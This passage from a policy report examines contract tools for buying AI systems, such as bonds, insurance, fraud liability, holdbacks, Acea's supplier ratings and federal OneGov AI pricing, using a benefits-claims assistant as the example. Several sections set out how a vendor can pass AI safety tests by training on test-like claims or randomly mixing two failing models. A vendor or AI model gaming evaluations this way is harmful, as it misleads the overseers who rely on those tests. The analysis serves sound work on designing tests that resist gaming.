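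Courts also limit bonds. Dickens and colleagues explain that American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes one side pay much more than the loss it caused. A $6.67m forfeit after $20m of harm should be fairly safe if the claimants' losses count. A $6.25m penalty for failing an audit, the amount calculated earlier for an agency that audits a fifth of its contracts, is more doubtful, because claimants may not have lost anything yet and the expected harm from skipping the mitigation is only $3m. A forfeit tied to harm is therefore easier to defend in court than a fine for skipped work, though it arrives later and punishes some careful vendors.

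A bond also gives the vendor a reason to hide failures. If the vendor can hide half of them, the forfeit has to double, as the table's second row shows. Forfeiture should therefore depend on the agency's own re-checks, not on appeals.

### What sureties do in construction

The best evidence on bonds comes from construction. US law requires a performance bond, normally worth 100% of the price, for federal construction contracts above $150,000. *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022) used a change in this threshold to compare similar projects with and without bonds between 2005 and 2015. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After the surety's fees, which the government pays through higher bids, the savings were about 4% of the budget for federal construction and 16% for mid-size projects.

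The study also gives suggestive evidence of how this happens. A surety that would have to pay for a failure has a reason to turn away builders it expects to fail and to monitor the rest while they work. In return for the fee, the government then gets a second inspector that loses money if a builder fails.

A surety may not be able to do this for AI. Construction delays and cost overruns are easy to see, and sureties have had decades to learn which builders finish on time. Nobody has a comparable record for vendors of benefits software. A surety that can't tell Vendor A from Vendor B will charge both the same fee, unless it sends someone to measure how many mistakes the reviewers catch.

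Federal rules are also an obstacle. According to the Department of Energy's text, agencies generally must not require performance bonds except for construction. They may make exceptions to protect the government's interest, such as when a vendor holds government property or receives large payments before delivery, but none of the listed examples concerns harm to the public. A performance bond normally comes with a bid guarantee, which would be at least $2m on a $10m bid and would further discourage small firms. The agency also has to put the bond in the contract from the start, since it usually can't demand one after award.

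The government has to get the surety's consent if it changes a contract to add new work or to move the price by more than 25% or $50,000. Replacing the underlying model at the same price does neither, so it wouldn't require consent, even though the new model could be much riskier than the one the surety agreed to cover. An AI bond would need its own rule for model updates, such as requiring a new test before the guarantee extends to the new model.

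### Bonds that fell short

Oil wells show what happens when a bond is too small. Companies that drill on US federal land must post a bond to ensure they plug their wells and restore the site. GAO reported in 2019 that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while clean-up cost about $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one. A company whose wells had stopped earning money could therefore save at least $17,000 on each low-cost well by going bankrupt and leaving the government to clean up.

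The amounts were low partly because the minimum bonds were set in 1951 and 1960 and never adjusted for inflation. A single bond could also cover all of a company's wells in a state, so the protection per well shrank as the company drilled more. An AI bond could become too small in the same way if an agency sets it for a pilot with 1,000 claims and doesn't raise it when the assistant goes on to decide a million. The agency can avoid this by setting the bond per claim handled, up to a limit, and reviewing it each year.

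### Insurance

An agency could require insurance instead of a bond. Fairly priced insurance for $20m of harm would cost about $4m without the mitigation and $1m with it. If the insurer can tell whether the vendor has done the mitigation, the vendor saves $3m in premiums by spending $1m. If it can't, the vendor pays the same premium either way and loses nothing more when harm occurs, so compulsory insurance gives it less incentive to mitigate than a bond would. Shavell reaches the same conclusion in general terms, using the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place but may not be able to tell how well the company trains its operators. Human review of benefit claims is more like operator training than a safety device.

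Partial cover is a compromise. If the policy pays only for harm above the first $6.67m, the vendor still stands to lose enough to make the mitigation worthwhile, and claimants can still recover the rest.

If a contract simply requires liability insurance, the vendor's policy may not cover AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for generative AI, drafted by the insurance data firm Verisk, to general liability policies. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered specialist cover since 2018, with policies that pay when an AI system performs worse than an agreed level. That kind of policy is more useful to an agency because the insurer has to test the system to price it. An agency should ask for the policy itself and read the exclusions, since a certificate of insurance usually doesn't list them.

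Some AI risks are too large for any private insurer to cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the US government insure them and charge developers for it. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts about how risky the run is. The experts would include the developers, who know the most and have the strongest reason to understate the risk. The survey would therefore pay respondents whose answers turn out to be more common than the others predicted, which rewards honesty when most others are honest. The government could also ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

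Trout's case for pricing by risk comes from nuclear power. The US government charged each plant an indemnity fee equal to its maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. An operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant, so the fee did not reward careful operation.

The proposal could repeat that mistake. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, and the sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. Two developers that train equally large models, one with good safeguards and one without, might pay nearly the same. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover each developer's safeguards, and the experts answering it would need the kind of access that outside evaluators have only begun to get.

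For a benefits agency, the idea is more useful on a small scale. A government could insure all its AI contracts itself and charge each vendor according to the catch rates its auditors measured. It would have the auditors' data, which private insurers lack, and vendors would not need to lock up cash.

### Paying for a false statement

A vendor can also lose money for lying, even if nothing goes wrong. The main US law on this is the False Claims Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Legal Tools for Maintaining Government Contractor Accountability* (2018) lists it among the laws agencies can use against contractors who win contracts by fraud. A vendor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood has to be material, which depends largely on whether the government would have refused to pay if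 it had known the truth.

Suppose a vendor certifies that its reviewers catch 90% of the assistant's mistakes and never checks whether they do. If a court decides that the government lost the $1m it paid for the review, the vendor owes $3m, and lying is unprofitable if the chance of getting caught is at least one in three. If the court decides that the whole $10m system was worthless without the review, the vendor owes $30m, and a chance of about 3% is enough to make lying unprofitable.

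The law also makes detection more likely. Any employee who knows of the fraud, such as a reviewer given ninety seconds per claim, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. An analysis on Mondaq reports 1,297 new suits of this kind in the 2025 fiscal year.

Yet the law punishes false statements, not weak mitigation. Vendor A truthfully certified that a trained reviewer approves every refusal. Vendor B is at greater risk if it certifies a catch rate of 90% and the rate later falls to 80%. An honest mistake isn't fraud, but a vendor that stops checking its figures may be reckless, which legally counts as knowing they are false. Both vendors are therefore safest promising as little as the agency will accept.

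Broad certifications make this worse. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which runs many of the federal government's shared contracts, published a draft AI clause that would make contractors responsible for their model suppliers' compliance. The Mondaq analysis gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to vouch for its supplier's compliance with every part of the clause, though its only agreement with the supplier is a standard online one that it can't negotiate. A cautious firm may decide not to bid, while a less cautious one may sign despite the risk.

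An agency can get more from the False Claims Act by writing the statement that the vendor has to make. It could require a monthly form with the number of planted errors and the number the vendor's reviewers caught, instead of asking whether the vendor has "appropriate human oversight". The vendor then can't protect itself with vague wording, because it has to enter a figure and a false one is fraud. A vendor whose reviewers caught only 12 errors out of 100 can report that truthfully without breaking the law, but the agency will know that the reviewers are failing and can use the figure to decide what to pay.

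## Payments that depend on measured results

An agency can tie payment to the number of planted errors that the vendor's reviewers catch each month. Unlike a bond that the vendor forfeits after harm, this payment doesn't have to wait for a $20m failure. But the vendor will raise the count in whatever way costs it least, which may not be mitigation.

### Holdbacks, bonuses and deductions

With a holdback, the agency might pay $8m of the $10m price as the work proceeds and keep back $2m until the assistant passes an acceptance test. With a bonus, it would agree to a price of $8m and add $2m for passing. The sums are identical, so a vendor that cares only about money should treat the two arrangements alike. A service deduction works in smaller steps, reducing the payment for any month in which the result falls short.

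Under a fixed price, the vendor bears the risk that the work costs more than expected, and the public bears the risk that the system works badly. Holdbacks, bonuses and deductions move some of the public's risk to the vendor, including the risk of bad results that are just luck.

Suppose an assistant with the mitigation passes the acceptance test 90% of the time and one without it passes 40% of the time. Mitigating pays the vendor if:

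(90% − 40%) × holdback ≥ $1m

The holdback therefore has to be at least $2m. A careful vendor still fails one test in ten, so it will add its expected loss of $0.2m to its price, as it would with a bond. A small firm may charge much more than that to accept a 10% chance of losing $2m.

Deductions reduce that risk. If the contract lasts three years, the agency can split the $2m into 36 monthly payments of about $56,000, each with its own test. If the pass rates are the same, the vendor still gains $1m on average by mitigating. Good and bad months partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of a careful vendor's income falls from $0.6m to $0.1m. This only works if the results are fairly independent from month to month, because a single lasting defect could make the vendor fail all 36 tests.

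The tests would also cost the agency $324,000 over the contract, at 300 claims a month and $30 a claim. In return, the vendor has a reason to keep paying its reviewers in the third year, whereas a holdback that the agency releases at acceptance gives the vendor no incentive after that day.

### When the vendor trains for the test

Now suppose the vendor has a third option, which is to spend $0.2m training the assistant on claims like those in the test. This raises the pass rate to 85% without reducing wrongful refusals in real use. The table shows what the vendor expects to keep after paying for mitigation or training, but before its other costs.

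| Vendor's choice | Cost | Chance of passing | $2m holdback | $10m holdback | $16m holdback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 40% | $8.8m | $4.0m | $0.4m |
| Train for the test | $0.2m | 85% | $9.5m | $8.3m | $7.4m |
| Mitigate | $1m | 90% | $8.8m | $8.0m | $7.4m |

With a $2m holdback, the vendor expects to make $0.7m more by training than by mitigating. It still prefers to train even if the agency holds back the entire $10m price. Mitigation costs $0.8m more than training and adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of passing, so the holdback would have to be at least $0.8m ÷ 0.05 = $16m to make mitigation worthwhile. The vendor would then have to work without pay until the test and also deposit $6m of its own money.

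The general rule is that the amount at stake has to be at least:

extra cost of mitigating ÷ extra chance of passing

An agency can hold back more money or improve the test. If testing on fresh claims cuts the trained vendor's pass rate from 85% to 70%, the necessary holdback falls from $16m to $4m, and at 50% it falls to $2m. A payment rule therefore depends on how well its test separates real mitigation from preparation, and spending $200,000 on a better test could do more than adding millions to the holdback.

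The same weakness makes a pass uninformative. Suppose the agency starts with a 50% estimate that the vendor mitigated the risk. If the vendor's alternative was to do nothing, a pass raises the estimate to 69%. If the alternative was to train for the test, a pass raises it only to 51%.

These pass rates are invented, and a real agency wouldn't know how much training for the test raises the pass rate. Before using the test in a contract, the agency could find out by hiring a small team to train an unmitigated assistant to pass it. If the team gets the assistant to an 85% pass rate in two weeks, the agency should change the test before considering the size of the holdback.

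### Vendors that name their own penalty

An agency can also use the stake to learn how likely each vendor is to fail. *Managing Project Failure Risk Through Contingent Contracts in Procurement Auctions* (Chen, Xu and Whinston, 2010) proposes that each bidder name a price and a penalty to pay if the project fails. The buyer reduces each price by a credit for the penalty, and the bidder with the lowest result wins. Each extra dollar of penalty earns a little less credit than the one before.

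For example, the credit for a penalty of t could be 0.4√t, with both in millions of dollars. A vendor with a 20% chance of failure does best by offering a $1m penalty, which earns a $0.4m credit. A vendor with a 5% chance does best by offering $16m, which earns $1.6m. The riskier vendor won't copy that offer, because the extra $15m of penalty would cost it $3m on average and earn it only $1.2m more in credit.

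After expected penalties, this rule gives the careful vendor a $0.6m advantage, which is less than the $1m cost of the mitigation. The agency could close the gap by raising the credit to 0.52√t, but the careful vendor would then offer a penalty of about $27m, which is more than the harm itself and more than many vendors could ever pay.

In the model, these auctions can leave both the buyer and society much better off than ordinary auctions. But a buyer that wants the best deal for itself always lets some failure-prone vendors with low costs beat more reliable ones, no matter how large the difference in reliability, because this keeps prices competitive.

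Chen and colleagues also assume that everyone can verify whether the project failed. Their motivating case is a computer system that Oregon's motor-vehicle department started in 1993, with a budget of $50m over five years. Within two years the estimate had risen to $123m over eight years. When the department tested a prototype in 1996, queues and complaints reached record levels in less than half a week, and the state cancelled the project. That failure was obvious without an expert, but the benefits assistant's wrongful refusals would be harder to notice because they don't produce queues.

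### Betting on the test

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules that attract every vendor that meets a requirement and no others. In their model, a regulator offers a set of licences, each of which sets how a vendor's revenue depends on test evidence, up to a maximum of R. A vendor pays an entry fee, C, and picks a licence. In a tender, the fee could be a deposit paid with the bid, and the revenue could be the part of the price that depends on results.

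With an ordinary pass-or-fail test, a provider whose model falls short will still enter if:

chance of passing by luck × R > C

In the simulation, the fee is 15% of the revenue, so a test that passes bad models more than 15% of the time attracts every provider that has one. If the test is so strict that good models pass less than 15% of the time, their providers leave too.

They therefore let providers bet on their results. The provider's revenue after n test cases is:

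revenue = C × (1 + λ(h₁ − τ)) × … × (1 + λ(hₙ − τ)), up to R

Here h is the score on each case, τ is the required average score, and λ is how heavily the provider bets. The provider can change λ as results come in, but must set it before seeing the next result.

Suppose the benefits agency requires reviewers to catch more than 80% of planted errors. A caught error scores 1 and a missed one scores 0. If the vendor bets λ = 0.625, each catch raises its stake by 12.5% and each miss halves it. With a starting deposit of $100,000 and a maximum of $2m, the vendor receives the following after 100 planted errors.

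| Errors caught | Vendor receives |
|---|---|
| 80 | About $1,200 |
| 85 | $68,000 |
| 88 | $775,000 |
| 90 or more | $2m |

A vendor whose reviewers catch exactly 80% gains nothing on average, because 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, and betting differently wouldn't change that. A vendor whose reviewers catch 90% expects to receive about $1.5m, or $1.4m after subtracting the deposit, which covers the $1m mitigation. The model guarantees only that a compliant vendor recovers its deposit, not what it spent to become compliant. If the maximum payment were $1m instead of $2m, the vendor wouldn't recover the cost of the mitigation.

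Singh and colleagues tried a related rule on software that tells land birds from water birds in photographs. One model had learned to rely on the background, because most water birds in its training pictures were on water. The other had been trained to make this shortcut less likely. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the second model's licence grew to the maximum, while the first model couldn't recover its fee. Almost all the difference came from hard pictures, such as a water bird on land. On easy pictures, the two earned about the same. The benefits agency would likewise waste most of its testing budget on simple claims that any assistant gets right.

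### Why a checklist breaks

Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect rule exists if and only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution is the pattern of results a model would produce over many tests. The set is closed if it includes its boundary, so a model that scores exactly at the threshold has to count as failing. It is convex if any random mixture of two models that fail the requirement also fails it.

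A requirement for one average score meets this condition, because mixing two models that both score below 0.8 can't produce an average above 0.8. A checklist usually doesn't meet it. Suppose the agency requires a score above 0.8 on housing claims and a score above 0.8 on disability claims, and a vendor has two models.

| | Housing claims | Disability claims | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
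| Model X | 0.95 | 0.70 | No |
| Model Y | 0.70 | 0.95 | No |
| X or Y at random, half the time each | 0.825 | 0.825 | Yes |

The models that fail this checklist are those that fail on housing or on disability. Each of these two groups is convex, but their union is not.

No rule that pays claim by claim can admit every vendor that complies and keep out every vendor that doesn't. Suppose a vendor tosses a coin to choose between models X and Y for each claim. This mixture meets both requirements, although X and Y each fail on their own. Its expected payment is the average of what X and Y would earn, so if it can recover the entry fee, at least one of the failing models can too.

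An agency that looks at scores over thousands of claims together has more information, and can pay only if both averages are above 0.8. This rule would reject X and Y but accept the mixture, so the vendor would pass without improving either model. If the two kinds of claim are equally common, the mixture makes as many mistakes as X alone and only spreads them more evenly. An agency that mainly wants to protect disabled claimants might accept that, but it would be harder to defend deciding two identical claims differently because of a coin toss.

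Singh and colleagues show the same trick with three forbidden patterns of results. A provider that mixed the three equally got a licence from a regulator that compared its results with each pattern separately, but not from one that also checked mixtures of them.

The proposed remedy is to treat every mixture of failing models as failing. This stops vendors from passing by mixing failing models, but it also excludes some vendors that comply honestly. If one failing model could score 1 on the first item and 0.8 on the second, and another could do the reverse, mixing them would give 0.9 on both. The agency would then have to reject every vendor whose two scores add up to 1.8 or less, including one with a single model that scores 0.88 on both. The requirement gets stricter as the list of items grows. With ten items and a threshold of 0.8 on each, a vendor would need an average above 0.98.

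The agency could instead replace the checklist with a single measure that vendors can't game by mixing, such as the expected harm from all wrongful refusals, with larger weights for the groups that an error hurts most. A vendor could then make up for bad decisions on disability claims with very good ones on housing, so the agency would have to decide in advance how much of this to allow.

A substitute measure can exclude honest vendors too. In a fairness experiment, Singh and colleagues wanted approval rates for two groups to differ by less than 60 percentage points, but their rule used how often decisions differed between two people picked at random, one from each group. A provider that approves 10% of one group and 65% of the other meets the requirement, with a gap of 55 points, but the rule treats it as non-compliant because its decisions differ for 62% of pairs.

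The model's biggest limitation for a buyer is that it defines compliance by the evidence itself, so a vendor that gets excellent results by training for the test counts as compliant. Singh and colleagues warn that a badly chosen requirement could give "false legitimacy to weak compliance standards". A payment rule cannot fix a test that fails to distinguish real mitigation from preparation for the test.

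### What highway contracts show

The best evidence that measured results can change what contractors do comes from road building. Lewis and Bajari (2011), in *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, studied projects that California's transportation department awarded between 2003 and 2008. Some used the A+B bidding described earlier, which scores contractors partly on how many days they promise to take. These contracts gave the winner explicit incentives to finish quickly.

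The contracts with time incentives finished 30–40% faster than otherwise similar projects, and the gains to commuters exceeded the extra cost to the state. Lewis and Bajari estimate that using the best version of the design for every contract would have been worth $1.14bn, nearly 22% of the contracts' total value. This estimate depends on a model of how firms would have bid, so it is less certain than the comparison of finishing times.

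A second study, Lewis and Bajari's *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* (2011), examined the concern that such contracts put too much risk on contractors. It used daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays on highway projects in Minnesota, and found evidence that contractors' effort depended on their incentives. Its simulations suggest that a better contract design would greatly increase the total benefit, taking traffic delays into account, without adding much risk for contractors.

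Andreyanov and colleagues cite the speed of highway construction as a standard example of quality that a contract can specify. Anyone can count the days until a road reopens, so the contractor and the state will rarely disagree by much. Commuters care about that same count, so a contractor can't score well without reopening the road sooner for them. AI safety is harder to specify, partly because a vendor can train a benefits assistant on test claims, and the assistant may then do well on the test but worse on real claims.

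Delay also occurs on every late project, while a serious failure of the assistant has a 5% or 20% chance of happening during the contract. The highway department can estimate the cost of a day's delay from the number of drivers, but the agency must price a wrongful refusal that it may never discover. Responsibility is also harder to assign, for the same reasons as with a bond.

Even on roads, the number of days a job takes doesn't measure how long the surface lasts. This is another case of the multitask problem, since a contractor with a strong incentive to hurry might neglect durability.

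The time a vendor takes to fix a fault is one part of AI safety that does resemble road delay. If wrongful refusals cost $20m over 100 days, fixing the fault a day sooner saves about $200,000. The agency could deduct money for each day between a confirmed fault and a working repair. As with a bond, the agency's own monthly re-check should trigger the deductions.

### Fees that nearly everyone earned

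If nobody can write a formula for payment, the buyer can pay according to its own judgement. The US Defense Department has used both approaches. Its incentive fees follow a formula. For example, the contractor may keep a share of any saving below a target cost and lose a share of any overrun. Its award fees depend on officials' ratings of the contractor, typically given every six months against a written plan. Award fees are meant for work where officials can't set objective targets, which includes much of AI safety.

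GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined 93 contracts from a population of 597 that carried award fees, incentive fees or both. The median award-fee contract paid 90% of the available fee, and GAO estimated that award fees totaled $8bn. Programs paid most of the fee whether results fell short of, met or exceeded expectations. Contractors received 70% or less of the fee in only 9% of rating periods, and nothing in 1%.

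On about half of the award-fee contracts, officials moved unearned fees into a later period, a practice known as rollover. This gave contractors another chance at an estimated $669m. Many programs also paid a large part of the fee for performance that the plan called "acceptable" or "satisfactory", though the fees are meant to motivate excellent work.

Part of the problem was that officials often rated how well managers responded to feedback, the quality of proposals or whether data arrived on time. A vendor can do well on all of these while its product falls behind schedule, just as the benefits vendor could file excellent monthly reports even if the decisions they covered were bad. The Missile Defense Agency's Airborne Laser program was one of the exceptions, because it tied fees to successfully demonstrating the system.

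The fee gives vendors little incentive if officials pay nearly all of it to nearly every vendor. If they would pay a careful vendor 95% of the fee and a careless one 85%, the fee would have to be $10m, the entire price of the benefits contract, to make the $1m mitigation worthwhile.

One advantage of formulas was that they automatically cut the contractor's fee when costs ran over. But about half of the 27 incentive-fee contracts that GAO reviewed had missed or seemed likely to miss their target price. In the one case with large savings, officials already knew from an earlier contract what the work should cost. The benefits agency could learn some of this from a short pilot before it sets any targets.

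Fees may still affect effort. Many weapons programs began with immature technology and unrealistic budgets, which no fee could fix. GAO also repeated in testimony to Congress in 2006 that the department had never collected the data needed to compare contracts with and without fees.

GAO recommended tying award fees to results, paying them only for above-satisfactory work, setting rules for rolling over unpaid fees and collecting data on whether the fees work. The Defense Department agreed fully with three of the seven recommendations and partly with the other four, but maintained that satisfactory work deserved some of the award fee. Congress cut one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft, by almost $65m because the program office had rolled over unpaid fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. Civilian agencies still had to put the government-wide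 guidance on such fees into practice.

The benefits agency could avoid the rollover problem by writing into the contract that any fee the vendor doesn't earn in a month lapses. It could also have a separate team run the planted-error test and use a formula to turn the result into a payment, so that the officials who work with the vendor every day don't make the decision. But if the test is easy to train for, this arrangement would reliably pay the wrong vendor.

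## The threat of losing future government business

To collect on a bond or keep a holdback, an agency needs a result that an arbiter would accept, but it can act on weaker evidence when choosing its next vendor. An official who visits the review room may become sure that the staff are rubber-stamping refusals. That judgment may never convince a court, but the official can still record it and count it against the vendor in the next tender. Economists call this kind of arrangement a relational contract. No court enforces it, and both sides keep to it because they want to continue doing business.

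### What the next contract is worth

Suppose the vendor makes $1m profit on each benefits contract when it does the mitigation, and a similar contract follows every three years. The vendor counts profit from the next contract at 80% of profit today, because it has to wait and the contract may never come. This fraction is its discount factor. All the later contracts together are then worth:

$1m × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = $1m × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $4m

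If the agency never again buys from a vendor it catches skipping the mitigation, the lost business replaces the penalty in Becker's condition for audits:

detection probability × value of future contracts ≥ saving from skipping

The saving is $1m, so a 25% chance of detection is just enough. Detection is easier here than in the earlier sections because the agency has to convince only itself. The vendor doesn't have to lock up cash, so the threat works on small firms that couldn't raise a bond.

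But the 25% depends on some generous assumptions.

| Change to the example | Value of future contracts | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | 25% |
| The agency wrongly drops 5% of careful vendors after each contract | $3.3m | 35% |
| A careful vendor wins only half of later tenders | $2m | 50% |
| Each contract lasts ten years, with the same profit and saving | $0.9m | Impossible |
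| Competition cuts the profit to $0.2m | $0.8m | Impossible |

The last row is a problem for a government that wants low prices, because a vendor that makes almost nothing on a contract won't mind losing the next one. To use the threat, the agency has to leave the vendor some profit, though it can leave less if the probability of detection is higher. At a probability of 50%, a profit of $0.5m per contract is enough.

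The threat also disappears if the vendor knows that the current contract is its last, for example because it plans to leave the market.

### Rating suppliers in Rome

After fatal accidents on jobs it had contracted out, Acea, which supplies electricity and water in the Rome area, tried scoring its suppliers' past work. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) follows the results for ten years. Acea's contracts had always included penalties, but the company never enforced them because Italian courts were too inefficient.

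In October 2007, Acea's engineers began checking work sites against a list of 136 items, such as protective equipment, warning signs and machinery, and marking each item pass or fail. A typical visit covered 34 items. Acea picked the sites at random each week and also picked each team of three engineers at random, to make bribery harder. Each supplier's reputation index, between 0 and 1, was the weighted share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months.

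That December, Acea told its suppliers that it would start using the index to award contracts. The formula was:

score = 0.75 × (1 − price ÷ reserve price) + 0.25 × reputation index

The reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. A supplier whose index is 0.3 higher can raise its bid by 10% of the reserve price and still get the same overall score. With a $10m reserve price, that increase would just cover the $1m mitigation. Acea's suppliers had a stronger incentive, because the same index counted in every tender they entered.

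Suppliers passed about 25% of the items before the announcement and more than 80% before the first scored auction in 2010. The rate later settled at about 90% until the data end in 2017. Compliance improved most on items with a large weight in the index, so suppliers were probably responding to the formula. Blackouts weren't part of the index, but they still became rarer and shorter compared with those at other Italian utilities, although the multitask model predicts that suppliers responding to a formula will neglect whatever it leaves out. Leaks didn't improve in Acea's water business, which the company had left out of the reform.

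Acea doesn't seem to have paid more for the better work. Just after the announcement, winning bids fell by 6–7% of the reserve price, because suppliers needed contracts to get audited and build up an index. Prices returned to roughly their old level once most suppliers had good scores. In the auctions that used the index, the study estimates that the average winner offered 26.8% off the reserve price, compared with 27% if price alone had decided, a statistically insignificant difference. An earlier version of the study, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), also found no significant overall change in prices.

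The likely explanation is that the index brought expensive, careful firms into closer competition with cheap, careless ones. This cut the average winner's profit by about 12%. The researchers value the reduction in blackouts at €6.6m a year. Their most pessimistic estimate from the price data is that Acea paid an extra €2.2m a year.

An agency buying AI is unlikely to get the same bargain. The winner's estimated profit on Acea's contracts was only about 1.6% of the reserve price, so suppliers probably weren't spending much on compliance, and many of the fixes, such as helmets and warning signs, are cheap. The mitigation in the benefits example costs 10% of the price. Acea also awarded about 43 of these contracts a year, so a supplier with a poor record would soon notice the effect, whereas a benefits agency may buy one assistant in several years.

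Acea dropped the scored auctions after about a year. Suppliers had complained, and people inside Acea disagreed about whether Italian and EU law allowed a buyer to score a bidder's history as well as its bid. Acea went back to choosing by price, but it kept the audits and let inspectors suspend work if they found major problems. Compliance stayed at about 90%, so the scoring can't explain the whole decade of high compliance. Compliance may have stayed high because of the audits, the power to suspend work, or the equipment that suppliers had already bought.

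It is still unclear how far EU law lets buyers consider past performance. According to a Bocconi University summary of the research, a 2014 EU directive lets them use it to limit who may bid, but Andreyanov and colleagues describe EU rules as essentially barring its use except after very serious misconduct. A buyer that has to treat every bidder alike may still have some leverage. *To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2025) compared handicapping suppliers that had performed badly with treating all bidders alike, and found that neither was always better at sustaining quality that a court couldn't verify.

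### Firms without a record

A past-performance rule can shut out new firms. If Acea had given newcomers an index of zero, a newcomer facing a rival with an index of 0.9 would have had to underbid it by 30% of the reserve price, or $3m in the benefits tender. Instead, Acea gave any firm with fewer than seven audits in the past year the average index of the bidders in that auction.

Even so, only three new firms bid after the announcement, while 36 of the 70 earlier bidders stopped. The reform may not be to blame, because firms left gradually and the average number of bids per auction stayed at about 11.

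Butler, Carbone and colleagues (2020), in *Past performance and entry in procurement*, used a laboratory game to test whether past-performance rules keep new firms out. Suppliers in the game competed repeatedly on price and quality. Some rules did keep new firms out, but well-designed ones could increase both entry and quality. The result is encouraging, though real suppliers may have to hire reviewers or build software before they can bid, and the players did not.

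An agency's most important design choice is probably the starting score for new vendors. Under Acea's rule, a vendor with a terrible record could set up a new company and start again with an average score. The agency could prevent this by attaching the record to the software and the people who run it, as well as to the company's name.

The Professional Services Council's *Past Performance Need Not Be Prologue in Government Contracts* describes a US General Services Administration competition that tied 40% of the points to past performance. A firm without an outstanding rating on at least five earlier contracts could not win. In a young market such as AI, such a rule would exclude most of the firms an agency might want to try.

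### Grades that nobody wants to defend

US federal agencies have rated their contractors since the 1990s. By 2011, they had to consider past performance in negotiated purchases above $150,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* (2011). The ratings go into a government-wide database that other agencies can consult, so in principle the whole federal government can draw on a contractor's record, as Acea could.

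Steven Kelman, who led federal procurement policy when the rating system began, explains in a piece for Brookings why it has worked badly. His staff feared that contractors would oppose the ratings, so they gave contractors the right to appeal to a higher-level official. An official who gives a bad rating may then spend tens of hours defending it, while a high rating causes no trouble, so officials give high ratings.

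Rarely giving bad ratings can ruin the incentive even if officials are good at spotting problems. If they notice 60% of the vendors that skip mitigation but give a bad rating to only one in five of the vendors they notice, the effective detection probability is 12%, less than half of what the benefits example requires.

The ratings also had simpler faults. The DoD Inspector General (2017) found that assessors at the Defense Department lacked training and that the system didn't require them to explain their ratings in writing. It warned that unreliable data might lead the department to hire poor performers.

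Ratings inflation may have eased since Kelman's policy took effect. The Professional Services Council, which represents contractors, cites a survey showing that "exceptional" ratings fell sharply between 2014 and 2018 and that "satisfactory" became the most common. An industry commentary published by Federal News Network says that more than half of companies still score above satisfactory. Both claims come from people with an interest in higher grades. Moving most vendors from "exceptional" to "satisfactory" also doesn't help a buyer much unless bad vendors get something lower.

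Acea's engineers had less to argue about because they recorded facts, such as whether a warning sign was in place. In the same way, an agency could have a randomly chosen team plant errors and rate vendors on the share their reviewers catch. An official can defend a count of 12 out of 100 more easily than an opinion that the vendor's oversight was "marginal".

### Sharing a blacklist

An agency that buys a benefits assistant every few years can't threaten a vendor with the loss of much future business. Several agencies could strengthen the threat by sharing a blacklist, so that a vendor barred by one is barred by all. *Should I Share or Should I Not?* (Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, 2025) shows that sharing multiplies the punishment but also spreads any mistaken blacklisting to every agency.

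Suppose five agencies each have a $10m contract with the same vendor, and each wrongly blacklists 5% of careful vendors after each contract. If the agencies keep separate lists, each needs a 35% chance of detecting skipped work to deter the vendor, as in the table above. If they share a list, about 22% is enough, even if the vendor considers skipping the work at all five.

If the error rate is 10%, sharing removes the vendor's financial incentive to do the mitigation. A careful vendor has a 41% chance of losing all five customers after each round of contracts, so it expects to earn only about $9.5m in total, counting later profits at their value today. A vendor that skips the mitigation everywhere makes $10m in the first round, so it will skip even if it is certain to get caught. With separate lists, a 45% chance of detection would still be enough to deter it. Agencies should therefore have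 a second team repeat a failed test before they share the result.

### Selling to the government for a dollar

How much a government can threaten an AI vendor depends on what the vendor earns or hopes to earn from it. In August 2025, OpenAI began offering its models to US federal agencies for $1 a year, and Anthropic agreed to the same price days later, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026). Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini. The deals were part of OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates software prices for the whole government. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

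The two $1 offers have ended. OpenAI's new deal gives agencies half off its usage prices for 27 months from October 2026 (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*). Anthropic followed in late October with 40% off (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has instead extended its old price (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

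| Vendor | First price | Price in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 a year | 50% off usage, no minimum purchase, until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 a year | 40% off usage, no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency, until 28 February 2027 |

Prices like the first ones are too low for a holdback to work. Withholding all of Google's $0.47 would not persuade anyone to spend $1m on mitigation. Bonuses and deductions set as a share of the price fail for the same reason.

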